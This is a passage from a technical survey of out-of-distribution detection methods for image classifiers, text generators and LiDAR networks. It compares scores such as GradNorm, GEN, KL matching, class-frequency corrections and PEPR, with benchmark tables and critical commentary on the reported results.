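The first factor is the feature norm, which measures how strongly the input activates the last internal layer. The second is how far the prediction is from the uniform distribution. Neither requires calculating a gradient.

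The distance factor hardly changes when a few similar classes share the probability. With 1,000 classes, it is 1.978 if one class has 99% and 1.974 if three sled-dog breeds have 33% each, while entropy rises from 0.13 to 1.21. GradNorm is therefore less likely than entropy to raise a false alarm on a husky that resembles a malamute, but also less likely to detect an OOD object when the classifier splits the probability between husky and fire engine.

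Huang and colleagues tested each factor separately on a large ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. FPR95 is the false positive rate when 95% of ID inputs are accepted.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature norm only | 74.65% | 71.00% |
| Distance from uniform only | 81.66% | 73.18% |
| GradNorm | 86.31% | 54.70% |
| Energy | 82.74% | 71.03% |
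| MSP | 79.29% | 76.96% |

The product works better than either factor alone because, on this network, both tend to be higher for ID images. This also explains why detection became much worse when they replaced the uniform distribution with one that puts all its probability on the predicted class. The second factor is then 2(1 − MSP), which is lower for ID images, so it counteracts the feature norm, which is still higher for them.

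But ID images do not have larger feature norms in every network. Liu, Lochman and Zach tested GradNorm on six ImageNet-1K classifiers with four OOD sets: OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O, whose photographs are especially likely to mislead classifiers. In the supplement to *GEN* (2023), they report an average AUROC of 55.8% for GradNorm and 81.6% for MSP. On Swin, a type of Vision Transformer, the feature norm alone had an AUROC of 4% on iNaturalist, which means that the OOD images nearly always had larger norms than the ID images. Distance from uniform alone had an AUROC of 94.6%, but multiplying it by the feature norm reduced the AUROC to 33.8%.

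GradNorm still worked well on another Vision Transformer, with an average of 90.3%. But an operator can't tell from the formula which way the norms will differ, and checking requires OOD examples. Performance also depends on the network's size. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the AUROC was 84.6% for the original network and 78.9% for one three times as wide.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found a similar dependence for detectors in general. Their four training sets range from CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Simple scores computed from the probabilities were best at finding mislabelled ID inputs. For OOD inputs, the best detectors varied with the network. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD sets, and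 scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive on more distant sets. On fine-tuned Vision Transformers, the best were mainly scores that measure how poorly a simplified description of the ID features fits the input.

### How GEN uses the small probabilities

Liu, Lochman and Zach proposed GEN (generalized entropy) for systems that reveal only the classifier's probabilities. It sorts the probabilities and adds up a function of the M largest:

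G(p) = Σ_k [p_k (1 − p_k)]^γ, summed over the M most probable classes

The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1, and the OOD score is G. Without the cut to M classes, G is an entropy in a broad sense because it is concave and does not depend on the order of the classes. Liu, Lochman and Zach show that the negative of any such entropy measures distance from the uniform distribution, apart from a constant. GEN therefore keeps the uniform reference but measures the distance differently.

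A small exponent makes the score very sensitive to small probabilities. With γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million contributes 0.25 to G, while one with a probability of 50% contributes 0.87. The same two classes contribute 0.000014 and 0.35 to Shannon entropy.

GEN can therefore use differences that KL matching almost ignores. In the four-class example, KL matching gave nearly equal scores to two confident predictions of "fire engine". GEN gives 1.24 to the prediction whose other logits are 12 below the top and 1.67 to the one whose other logits are only 9 below, so it ranks the weaker prediction as more suspicious, as MaxLogit did. However, GEN depends on exact values for tiny probabilities, so it loses most of this information if an online service rounds its outputs to four decimal places.

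This sensitivity also explains why GEN needs the cut. If 900 of 1,000 classes each have a probability of one in a hundred million, together they contribute about 143 to the full sum. If each probability were ten times larger, they would contribute about 180, while still holding less than 0.01% of the total probability. By comparison, changing two classes from 99.9% and 0.1% to an even split adds only 0.74, so random variation in the tail could easily hide a change that matters.

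Keeping only the top 100 classes removes most of this noise, but it also changes the reference slightly. The highest-scoring prediction is now uniform over 100 classes and scores 63.0, while a prediction uniform over all 1,000 classes scores 50.1. This probably makes little difference, since few real predictions are that spread out.

The next table gives the average AUROC over the four OOD sets, from the *GEN* supplement.

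| Score | Six classifiers | Swin only | ViT-B/16 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.55% | 87.58% | 89.33% |
| MaxLogit | 81.85% | 88.42% | 94.56% |
| Energy | 80.08% | 87.81% | 94.89% |
| Shannon entropy | 83.09% | 89.60% | 91.91% |
| GEN | 85.74% | 91.46% | 94.31% |

GEN beat the other four scores on five of the six classifiers, all except ViT-B/16. KL matching, which uses templates, averaged 85.07% on these networks, better than plain entropy but slightly worse than GEN, which needs no ID data.

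The table may overstate GEN's lead. Liu, Lochman and Zach chose M = 100 and γ = 0.1 by trying different values on the same four OOD sets. They then checked these settings on SUN and Places, which they had not used for tuning. GEN still had the highest average AUROC of the post-hoc scores they compared there, at 83.9%, but its lead over MSP shrank from 4.2 points to 0.8. Both the tuning and the test images may have contributed to the drop in its lead, since SUN and Places contain some images that are hard to tell from ID ones.

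The settings may not carry over to other classifiers either. A cutoff of 100 classes keeps a tenth of those in ImageNet-1K but all of those in CIFAR-100, and it is unclear from the tests what cutoff to use with 20,000 classes. Using more classes reduced accuracy on most of the other networks but not on ViT-B/16. Rescaling the logits, a common way to make a classifier's confidence more accurate, also affects the results. Dividing them by 2 lowered GEN's AUROC from 91.5% to 87.2%. The supplement describes these figures as averages over six classifiers, but they match the results for Swin alone.

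The energy score also improved on most of the six networks when Liu, Lochman and Zach computed it from only the largest logits, with ViT-B/16 again the exception. With many classes, the smallest logits seem to add more noise than information.

### Class frequencies as the reference

Real training sets often have many images of some classes and few of others. Jiang and colleagues argue that a uniform reference is then wrong. They assume that what an OOD input looks like is independent of the ID labels, so an OOD input provides no evidence for any class, and the probability of each class k stays at π_k, its share of the training images. The right reference for OOD inputs is therefore π, which is uniform only when the classes are balanced.

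The argument is more plausible as a claim that classifiers, on average, lean towards the most common training classes when an input gives little evidence of its class. Taken literally, it would mean that every OOD input gets the same prediction. A donut would then be no more likely to be labelled "bagel" than "fire engine", and detection would be trivial.

The average of KL matching's templates, weighted by the number of inputs behind each, is the classifier's average prediction on ID inputs. Ordinary training pushes that average towards the class frequencies. Jiang and colleagues treat closeness to this average as a sign of an OOD input, even though KL matching treats closeness to any one template as a sign of an ID input. They found that using average predictions instead of label counts changed the average AUROC by at most 0.03 points, so an operator without the training labels can still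 estimate π.

They change MSP and GradNorm by putting π where the uniform distribution was:

S_MSP+π(x) = max_k (p_k − π_k)

S_GradNorm+π(x) = (Σ_i |h_i|) × (Σ_j |p_j − π_j|)

Both changes lower the score of a prediction that favors a common class. A completely certain prediction has a distance factor of 1.6 if its class makes up 20% of the training data, and almost 2 if its class makes up 0.01%.

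Energy and ODIN have no explicit reference distribution to replace, so Jiang and colleagues multiply these scores by a weight, 1 − cos(p, π), where p is the predicted distribution and π is the vector of class frequencies. The weight is close to zero when p nearly matches π.

To test these changes, they trained a ResNet-101 on a very imbalanced selection of ImageNet-1K images. The table gives the average AUROC over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The last column shows the effect of the same correction for a network trained on the full, balanced ImageNet-1K.

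| Score | Original | With class frequencies | Change with balanced classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.03% | 60.71% | none |
| GradNorm | 71.26% | 76.05% | none |
| Energy | 59.93% | 73.02% | −0.02 points |
| ODIN | 60.69% | 77.73% | +0.04 points |

The gains disappear when the classes are balanced. For MSP and GradNorm, this follows from the formulas, because π is then uniform. With MSP, for example, subtracting 1/K from every probability does not change the ranking of inputs.

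MSP gains little even on the imbalanced data, because with 1,000 classes most of the class frequencies π_k are much smaller than the differences in confidence between images. In GradNorm, the distance factor is close to 2 for almost every confident prediction, so small differences in class frequency can change the ranking.

ODIN's gain of 17 points comes almost entirely from the weight. Jiang and colleagues divide ODIN's logits by 1,000, which makes its scores nearly the same for every image, so the weight determines the ranking. The weight had an AUROC of 77.65% when used alone as a score.

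The results also depend on which classes are rare. Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on ten training sets with randomly chosen rare classes. The average gain for GradNorm was 2.7 points, compared with 4.8 in the main test, and the weight alone did worse than uncorrected GradNorm on all four OOD sets. On ten randomly chosen sets with only mild imbalance, the gain for GradNorm was about 0.3 points.

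With few classes, the correction can be too strong. When Jiang and colleagues trained a network on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 images as the OOD set, correcting MSP lowered its AUROC from 81.8% to 74.8%. If one of ten classes makes up 40% of the data, a certain prediction of that class scores 0.60, which is less than the 0.69 for a prediction that gives 70% to a class with 1% of the data.

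### Rare classes gain and common classes may lose

An average over all classes hides a trade-off. Jiang and colleagues also measured GradNorm separately for common classes (more than 100 training images each) and rare classes (fewer than 20 each).

| OOD set | Common classes, before and after | Rare classes, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 82.7% → 87.6% | 82.5% → 93.4% |
| SUN | 73.1% → 68.1% | 75.1% → 81.8% |
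| Places | 68.9% → 61.7% | 71.6% → 78.5% |
| Textures | 51.6% → 52.6% | 58.6% → 69.4% |

Rare classes gained on every set, but common classes lost 5 points on SUN and 7 on Places. The ID test images come from ImageNet's validation set, which has the same number of images for each class. If a deployed system receives common classes far more often than rare ones, the losses count for more than they do in the averages, and the correction could make detection worse overall.

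Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, give a formula that helps to explain the trade-off. They trained three detectors on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. All three tended to reject ID images from rare classes and to accept OOD images that the classifier had assigned to common ones. To correct this, Liu, Fu and colleagues multiply the detector's estimate of the probability that an input is ID by

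β(x) = Σ_k γ_k(x) p_k(x) / π_k

Here γ_k(x) corrects for how the images within each class differ between the balanced and imbalanced data (it is unrelated to the exponent in GEN). If the classes are balanced, γ_k and π_k both equal 1/K, so β is 1 and nothing changes.

With ten classes and γ_k fixed at 1/K, β for a prediction made with full confidence is 0.25 if the class makes up 40% of the training data and 25 if it makes up 0.4%. Multiplying a probability by 25 can push it above 1, which suggests that frequencies alone overcorrect. β converts an estimate suited to the training frequencies into one suited to inputs balanced across classes. When inputs arrive in the same class proportions as the training data, the original estimate is already appropriate.

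On the imbalanced CIFAR-10 data, applying β to an already trained detector with a constant γ raised its AUROC only from 90.06% to 90.34%. Borrowing values of γ for each class from another trained model raised it to 90.86%. Building the correction into training, so that the network learned γ for each input, raised it to 92.23%. Liu, Fu and colleagues also combined their training method with PASCL, an existing method for imbalanced data, and tested it on an imbalanced version of ImageNet-1K, where the AUROC rose from 68.00% to 74.69%. These last two gains require retraining the network, and in both tests the training also used a separate set of OOD images.

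## Can the reference be a store or a learned model of past predictions?

KL matching keeps one average prediction per class, even if the classifier responds to that class in several ways. Suppose a classifier has four classes: husky, malamute, dog sled and teapot. Half of the husky photographs show a dog on its own, and for these the classifier splits its probability between husky and malamute. The other half show a dog in harness, and for these it splits its probability between husky and dog sled. The table compares these made-up predictions with the average template and with a store that holds one prediction of each kind.

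| Prediction | Husky, malamute, dog sled, teapot | KL to the template | KL to the nearest stored prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on its own | 0.60, 0.38, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Dog in harness | 0.60, 0.01, 0.38, 0.01 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Even mixture | 0.60, 0.195, 0.195, 0.01 | 0 | 0.45 |

The template equals the even mixture, which no husky photograph produces. KL matching therefore gives that mixture a perfect score and treats both ordinary kinds of husky as slightly unusual. The store instead scores the mixture as more unusual than either kind of husky. Other detectors keep anywhere from one number per class to thousands of whole predictions.

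### One threshold per class

*Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* stores one threshold per class, set so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images the classifier assigns to that class. With 1,000 classes, that is 1,000 numbers, compared with a million template entries. The thresholds correct for classes that the classifier usually predicts with low confidence.

The next table gives results for MaxLogit on three networks. The middle columns show how unevenly a single threshold affects the classes, and the last two show the share of OOD images that the detector misses.

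| Network | Classes | Lowest ID acceptance | Highest ID acceptance | Missed, single threshold | Missed, class thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 10 | 91.2% | 97.5% | 39% | 42% |
| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 100 | 83.8% | 100% | 73% | 71% |
| ImageNet-1K DenseNet | 1,000 | 72.9% | 100% | 57% | 65% |

The range of acceptance rates widens with more classes, partly by chance. ImageNet-1K has 50 validation images per class, so sampling noise alone would give the rates a standard deviation of about 3 points, compared with the measured 4.8. Separate thresholds reduced it to 0.6, which is less than sampling noise would produce on new images. The test therefore probably reused the images that set the thresholds, and new ones would show a wider spread.

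Treating the classes equally did not improve detection. On ImageNet-1K, the share of missed OOD images rose by 8 points, probably because a lower threshold for a low-confidence class also lets in the OOD images that the classifier assigns to it.

The main benefit of a separate threshold for each class is a steadier false alarm rate when the mix of classes changes after deployment. With a single threshold on ImageNet-1K, the detector rejects 27% of ID images in the worst class. If that class became common, the overall false alarm rate would rise well above the intended 5%. Separate thresholds are hard to set for rare classes, though, because with 20 validation images in a class, the threshold depends on the one or two lowest scores.

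### Fisher-Rao distance to a class centre

Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *Igeood*, keep one reference distribution per class, as KL matching does, but replace the KL divergence with the Fisher-Rao distance. Scaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

FR(p, q) = (2/π) arccos Σ_k √(p_k q_k)

The distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no class in common. Swapping p and q does not change it, and a reference entry near zero cannot produce a very large penalty.

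It also ranks some predictions differently. In the earlier sled-dog example, B (husky or fire engine), C (very sure husky) and D (almost undecided) had KL scores of 0.96, 0.50 and 0.90. Their Fisher-Rao distances to the same husky template are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.37, so C now looks slightly more unusual than D.

Gomes and colleagues group the training images by true label and use gradient descent to find the centre that minimises the average Fisher-Rao distance to each group's predictions. A more important departure from KL matching is their score, the sum of the distances to all K centres, which gave slightly better detection than the distance to the nearest centre. A low sum indicates an OOD input, because a vague prediction lies at a moderate distance from many centres, whereas a confident one lies far from every centre except its own.

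The sum loses much of the information about which classes share the probability. If each centre puts almost all its probability on its own class, the distance to centre k depends only on p_k, so reordering the classes does not change the sum. For small probabilities, each distance is roughly 1 − (2/π)√p_k, so the score behaves much like a Rényi entropy of order 1/2.

The gains were small. Gomes and colleagues tested two networks on each of three data sets with 10 or 100 classes. Their score averaged an AUROC of 85.7%, compared with 85.2% for energy and 84.8% for MSP. The largest gain over energy was on a CIFAR-100 DenseNet, where AUROC rose from 71.6% to 73.2%. On a CIFAR-100 ResNet, both scores gave 75.5%. They chose the temperature, a constant that divides the logits, using a separate set of OOD images.

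### A store of predictions for text generators

To choose each token (a word or part of a word), a text generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so it works like a classifier with tens of thousands of classes. Templates fit these classes badly because a token such as "the" is the top prediction in many unrelated contexts.

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, score the whole output instead. An OOD input here is a text in a language or on a subject for which the model was not trained. Their method covers two cases, one without any reference texts and one with a set of ID texts. Both use either the Fisher-Rao distance or the Rényi divergence:

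D_α(p || q) = log(Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence approaches the KL divergence. Smaller values of α give more weight to improbable tokens.

Without reference texts, the detector compares each next-token distribution p with the uniform distribution and averages the results over the output. With the Rényi divergence, each comparison gives log K − H_α(p), where K is the vocabulary size and H_α is the Rényi entropy.

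The published formula flags confident outputs, whose distributions are far from uniform, whereas entropy detectors for image classifiers flag those close to uniform. But Darrin and colleagues also describe the score as the model's average uncertainty, which would suggest the opposite direction, so a user should check the sign in the code. Confident failures are plausible in translation, since a Spanish-to-English model given Catalan sentences often copied them unchanged.

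With reference texts, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a set of training inputs. For each one, average the next-token distributions over the whole output, and store the result.
2. Average the next-token distributions for the new input in the same way.
3. Find the smallest divergence from any stored average to the new one. A high value indicates an OOD input.

The stored distribution is the first argument of the divergence, whereas in KL matching it is the second. The order makes no difference for the Fisher-Rao distance or the Rényi divergence with α = 1/2, because both are symmetric. Both also depend only on the sum Σ_k √(p_k q_k), so with a store they rank all inputs identically. If the Rényi version performs better, the difference must come from a different α or another setting, such as the temperature.

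A store can take less memory than templates when the label space is large. With a vocabulary of 60,000 tokens, 1,200 stored texts take about 0.29 GB in 32-bit numbers, while one template per token would take 14.4 GB. In the tests on dialogues, storing more than about 1,200 texts hardly changed the results. Scoring an input took about 0.09 seconds with the store and 0.002 seconds with the uniform reference.

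### How well the store detects unfamiliar text

Darrin and colleagues tested translation models and a chatbot. In the language tests, they gave a translation model sentences in another language, such as Portuguese for a Spanish model or Afrikaans for a Dutch one. In the domain tests, they gave medical or parliamentary text to models whose usual input was everyday sentences or news. The chatbot was trained for task-oriented conversations, and its OOD inputs came from meetings, telephone calls and other dialogues. They averaged the ordinary MSP and energy scores over the tokens.

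| Score | AUROC, language | AUROC, domain | AUROC, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87% | 79% | 66% |
| Energy | 89% | 79% | 65% |
| Fisher-Rao, uniform reference | 93% | 81% | 76% |
| Rényi, uniform reference | 95% | 85% | 79% |
| Fisher-Rao, store | 88% | 81% | 76% |
| Rényi, store | 88% | 86% | 86% |

Using the whole distribution helps. The uniform reference beats MSP and energy in every column and needs no stored data. Compared with the uniform reference, the store scores 7 points higher on dialogues but 7 points lower on languages.

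The loss comes from closely related languages. On Catalan, the AUROC of the Rényi score for a Spanish model fell from 91% with the uniform reference to 70% with the store. On Portuguese, it fell from 95% to 78%, and on French it was about 100% with either reference.

Averaging the distributions may explain part of this pattern. Suppose a model assigns all its probability to "red" at one step and to "car" at the next. The average gives each word 50%, as if the model had split its probability evenly between them at both steps. The stored averages therefore contain more information about which words an output uses than about how sure the model was, which suits detecting a change of topic in a conversation.

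The detailed results also include a variant labelled "mean", which probably averages over the store instead of using its nearest entry. The nearest entry did much better on everyday conversations from the DailyDialog set, with an AUROC of 91% against 60% for the mean, but worse on Catalan, with 70% against 77%.

Darrin and colleagues also compare their scores with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from the average training features. In their summary, its AUROC on languages is 92%, higher than the store's. But its AUROC averages only 81% across their results for the six language pairs, so this comparison is unreliable. On dialogues, its AUROC was 84%, close to the store's 86%.

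Results on larger models were weaker. German sentences served as the OOD inputs for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model whose training did not specifically include German. The Rényi score had an AUROC of 58% with the uniform reference and 71% with the store, compared with 59% for MSP. For NLLB, a translation model built to cover as many languages as possible, the researchers used sentences that did not match the declared source language. The likelihood of the generated text was the best detector, with an AUROC of 80%, compared with 54% for the Fisher-Rao score with the store. They attribute this to NLLB covering these languages, which made the inputs inconsistent with the setting but not really OOD.

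### Does better detection give better translations?

An operator may want the detector to remove inputs that the model handles badly, which are not necessarily the OOD ones. Darrin and colleagues tested this by discarding the flagged inputs and measuring the BLEU score (word overlap with a human translation) of the remaining translations. Each threshold kept about 80% of ID inputs.

| Filter | OOD inputs removed | Average BLEU of what remains |
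|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 48.1 |
| Likelihood of the output | 44% | 55.3 |
| Fisher-Rao, uniform reference | 46% | 54.9 |
| Rényi, uniform reference | 62% | 54.8 |
| Rényi, store | 60% | 51.0 |

Likelihood gave the highest BLEU, although its AUROC was only 78% on languages and 73% on domains. The store removed far more OOD inputs but improved the translations much less. Detecting OOD inputs and improving translations are evidently different goals, and the uniform-reference scores are the best compromise between them.

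For example, the Spanish model's average BLEU was 59.4 on medical sentences and 59.6 on everyday ones, so there was little reason to reject the medical sentences. The store still rejected many of them, removing the ones that the model translated best and lowering the average for the rest to 44.5.

A store makes decisions easier to inspect because an operator can look up the nearest stored text. For the Catalan sentence "Austràlia no és Àustria", the nearest stored text was the Spanish "La vida no es fácil" ("life is not easy"), which has a similar structure.

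### Stored logits in image classifiers

An image classifier can also use a store, with logits in place of probabilities so that the detector keeps the overall level that the softmax discards. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes a version with a separate store for each class. The score is the distance from the new input's logit vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training examples of class c:

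d(x, c) = ‖z(x) − z(x_k,c)‖

This can catch an input whose top logit is ordinary for the class but whose other logits form an unusual combination, which MaxLogit cannot.

*Class-wise Thresholding* tested a nearest-neighbour detector on logits. With a single threshold on a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, it missed 35% of OOD images, compared with 39% for MaxLogit. On CIFAR-100, it missed 77%, compared with 73% for MaxLogit. The number of classes may not be the cause of this reversal. The researchers tuned the nearest-neighbour settings for the best CIFAR-10 results on the test data, then reused them for CIFAR-100, which favours the detector with 10 classes and puts it at a disadvantage with 100.

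They did not run this detector on ImageNet-1K because it scaled poorly. Storing the logits of all 1.28 million training images would take about 5 GB, and a plain search would compare each new image's logits with all of them.

### PEPR predicts features from the class distribution

A trained network can replace the store. Yang and colleagues developed PEPR (predicted embedding power regression) to avoid the cost of templates in very large label spaces. It works in three steps:

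1. Add a few trainable layers between a frozen backbone and the classifier. Their output is a list of 256 numbers, the embedding z. Normalisation gives each number an average of zero over the training images, with mostly negative values and a few large positive ones.
2. Train a second network, the regressor R, to predict z from the predicted distribution p(x) alone.
3. Score a new input by the size of the positive part of the predicted embedding:

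S_PEPR(x) = (1/n) Σ_i max(R_i(p(x)), 0)²

Here n is the length of the embedding, and a higher score means the input is more in-distribution. The regressor learns to output the average embedding of training images with similar predictions. If a prediction is familiar, those images share some strong features, so their average is large. The researchers expect an unfamiliar prediction to give values near zero, which is the average over all images. Training does not guarantee this, because the regressor never sees such predictions, so the support for it has to come from the test results.

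For 1,000 classes, the regressor needs about 0.7 million weights, while KL matching's templates have 1 million entries. For 21,841 classes, the regressor needs about 11 million weights, and the templates have 477 million entries.

Yang and colleagues used ImageNet-1K as the ID set and 14 OOD sets: iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures and the ten groups of the Species data. They repeated each experiment ten times. MOS had an average AUROC of 82.4%, and PEPR, which uses only the predicted distribution, had 82.5%. C-PEPR, which adds a small multiple of the actual embedding's squared size to the PEPR score, reached 84.2%.

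Both versions of PEPR used the grouped classes of MOS in these tests. With an ordinary softmax, PEPR's average fell to 78.4%, slightly below the 78.9% that KL matching achieved under the same condition. Grouping therefore accounts for most of PEPR's apparent advantage over templates. Yang and colleagues suggest that ordinary softmax probabilities may be too concentrated on a few classes for the regressor, or that grouping produces better embeddings.

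PEPR's results also vary more between runs than those of MOS. The standard deviation of the average AUROC was 0.9 points for both versions of PEPR and 0.1 for MOS. On arachnids, PEPR's standard deviation reached 5.3 points. Averaging ten regressors raised PEPR from 82.5% to 83.5% but reduced the standard deviation only to 0.8.

The ranking also depends on the choice of OOD sets. C-PEPR averaged 85.4% on the ten species groups, against 79.6% for MOS. On the other four sets, C-PEPR averaged 81.2% and MOS 89.6%. C-PEPR scored only 56.0% on Textures, where KL matching scored 83.2%. The ten species groups make up most of the overall average, and giving them the same total weight as the other four sets would put MOS ahead. With both detectors set to accept 95% of ID images, MOS also had the lower, and so better, average false positive rate (FPR95), at 52.5% against 56.9%.

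The extra layers have another cost. Classification accuracy was about 75.1% with them and 77.4% for MOS without them.

### A learned class table for laser scans

LiDAR scanners on self-driving cars measure the surroundings with laser pulses, and a network assigns each measured point a class such as road, building or bicycle. Some classes have far more points than others because most points belong to large surfaces. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned table to correct OOD scores for this imbalance.

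The table has one row of d numbers for each class. For each point, the network turns the logits into a vector of length d and compares it with every row. It then averages the rows, giving more weight to those that match the vector more closely, and computes a correction factor w from this average and the original vector. The final score is the ordinary OOD score multiplied by w, which is never below 1.

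The network learns each row of this table during training, along with its other weights, instead of averaging past predictions, so the method is not post-hoc. The training also uses OOD examples. Li and colleagues make artificial ones by raising random patches of road into irregular lumps. They also use real points that have no class label, such as those on rubbish bins and parking meters, but treat them as only probably OOD.

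The tests used road scenes with unexpected objects such as chairs and buckets. OOD points are so rare that AUROC can be high even when most flagged points are false alarms, so the table also gives average precision (AP), which is high only if the top-scoring points are OOD. The extended energy score adds an extra OOD logit for each class. All five versions used OOD training.

| Score and correction | AUROC | AP |
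|---|---|---|
| Energy, no correction | 98.50% | 56.88% |
| Energy, fixed class frequencies | 97.99% | 23.87% |
| Energy, learned table | 99.37% | 66.54% |
| Extended energy, no correction | 99.18% | 58.69% |
| Extended energy, learned table | 99.53% | 74.24% |

The learned table raised AP by about 10 points with energy and 16 with extended energy. Correcting for class frequencies, as Jiang and colleagues do, more than halved AP. Li and colleagues attribute this drop to class sizes that differ by several orders of magnitude.

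The best earlier detector on these scenes had an AP of 6.94%, so most of the improvement was there without the table. The choice of OOD training examples mattered more than the table. Training the extended-energy detector only on the unlabelled points, and treating them as certainly OOD, gave an AP of 2.09%.

Driving data sets have only about twenty classes, so it is unclear whether a learned table would help with thousands. The table's size would not be an obstacle, because it grows only in proportion to K.

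## How well does KL matching work on classifiers with 1,000 classes?

On ImageNet-1K classifiers, KL matching usually separates ID from OOD images slightly better than MSP. It trails MaxLogit and energy by a point or two on some networks and beats MaxLogit by more than ten points on others. The best scores that use a network's internal features now do better than all four.

### The original test

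Hendrycks and colleagues first tested KL matching on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Three of their six OOD sets were synthetic: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (every pixel value is 1 or −1) and computer-generated blobs. The other three contained photographs from Textures and two scene collections, LSUN and Places365. The table gives the AUROC.

| OOD set | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
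| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Rademacher noise | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Blobs | 80% | 79% | 99% |
| Textures | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| LSUN | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Places365 | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Published mean | 85.2% | 87.2% | 88.7% |
| Mean of the three photograph sets | 78.0% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

KL matching has the highest published mean only because of the blobs. Without them, MaxLogit averages 89.0% and KL matching 86.8%. On photographs alone, KL matching is 3 points better than MSP and about 1 point worse than MaxLogit. The published mean for MSP looks wrong. Its six results average 83.8%, and rounding can't explain the difference.

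A set of synthetic images may provide less evidence than its size suggests. Blob images look much alike, so a network may give most of them similar predictions. In the extreme case, they all get the same OOD score, so thousands of them provide no more evidence than one, and the AUROC is the share of ID images with a lower score.

Such results can change easily, as the second network in the test shows. That network is a ResNet-50 trained on the 365 scene classes of Places365. Places69 contains scenes from 69 other classes.

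| OOD set | MSP | MaxLogit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 96% | 93% |
| Rademacher noise | 89% | 93% | 100% |
| Blobs | 72% | 98% | 93% |
| Textures | 65% | 79% | 79% |
| Places69 | 61% | 64% | 65% |
| Published mean | 76.0% | 85.8% | 85.8% |

On this network, MaxLogit is better than KL matching at detecting blobs and worse at detecting Rademacher noise, the reverse of the ImageNet results. On the two sets of photographs, the two scores perform almost equally well, and both are much better than MSP.

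Hendrycks and colleagues also report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which matters to an operator who has time to inspect only the few images with the highest OOD scores. On the ImageNet network, KL matching averaged an AUPR of 44% on the three photograph sets, compared with 30% for MaxLogit and 24% for MSP. Its highest scores were therefore the most reliable of the three, even though its AUROC was slightly below MaxLogit's. KL matching had no such advantage on the Places365 network, where it and MaxLogit had AUPRs of 12% and 11% on Textures, and 6% each on Places69.

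### A standard benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5 replaced the synthetic images and scene collections with five sets of photographs, two near-OOD and three far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues used it to test a ResNet-50 with publicly available ImageNet-1K weights. The last column gives the average over the five sets.

| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | Mean of five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | 81.55% |
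| MSP after temperature scaling | 77.14% | 87.56% | 83.39% |
| KL matching | 76.64% | 87.60% | 83.22% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 84.04% |
| MaxLogit | 76.46% | 89.57% | 84.33% |

This result agrees with the photograph sets in the original test, where KL matching also falls between MSP and MaxLogit. Zhang and colleagues report ImageNet-1K results for 19 post-hoc detectors, and KL matching ranks fifth on near-OOD and twelfth on far-OOD. ASH, which alters the network's internal activations before computing a score, leads both groups with 78.17% on near-OOD and 95.74% on far-OOD. KL matching is much further behind ASH on far-OOD than on near-OOD.

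The second row of the table weakens the case for KL matching the most. MSP with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant, does as well on this network as KL matching does with a million template entries. Most of the benefit of KL matching over MSP may therefore come from making better use of the smaller probabilities, and less from information about which classes the classifier tends to confuse. A constant above 1 also gives the smaller logits more influence on the score, but it contains no information about specific classes.

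### Eleven ImageNet networks

Results from a single network are weak evidence for ranking detectors. Lee and Kang tested the same scores on 11 publicly available ImageNet-1K networks, with the same five OOD sets. The table gives averages over the networks, and the last column gives each score's mean AUROC on the network where it did worst. FPR95 is measured here at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs.

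| Score | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | AUROC, five sets | FPR95 | AUROC, worst network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 71.75% | 78.52% | 75.81% | 63.38% | 52.52% |
| MaxLogit | 75.54% | 84.36% | 80.83% | 58.52% | 72.05% |
| MSP | 77.17% | 85.24% | 82.01% | 61.47% | 77.50% |
| KL matching | 77.31% | 88.53% | 84.04% | 59.60% | 79.22% |
| GEN | 79.89% | 90.09% | 86.01% | 53.14% | 80.66% |
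| Mahalanobis++ | 79.93% | 92.28% | 87.34% | 46.22% | 72.01% |
| VarRatio | 81.98% | 93.82% | 89.08% | 41.83% | 81.45% |

KL matching now leads MaxLogit by 3.2 points and energy by 8.2. Its lead over MSP comes almost entirely from the far-OOD sets, since the two scores are nearly equal on near-OOD. KL matching is also fairly steady, with a worst result of 79.2%, on ResNet-18. Among the detectors in this comparison that were not tuned on OOD data, only VarRatio has a better worst result. This matters to an operator who has no OOD images to test whether a score suits a particular network.

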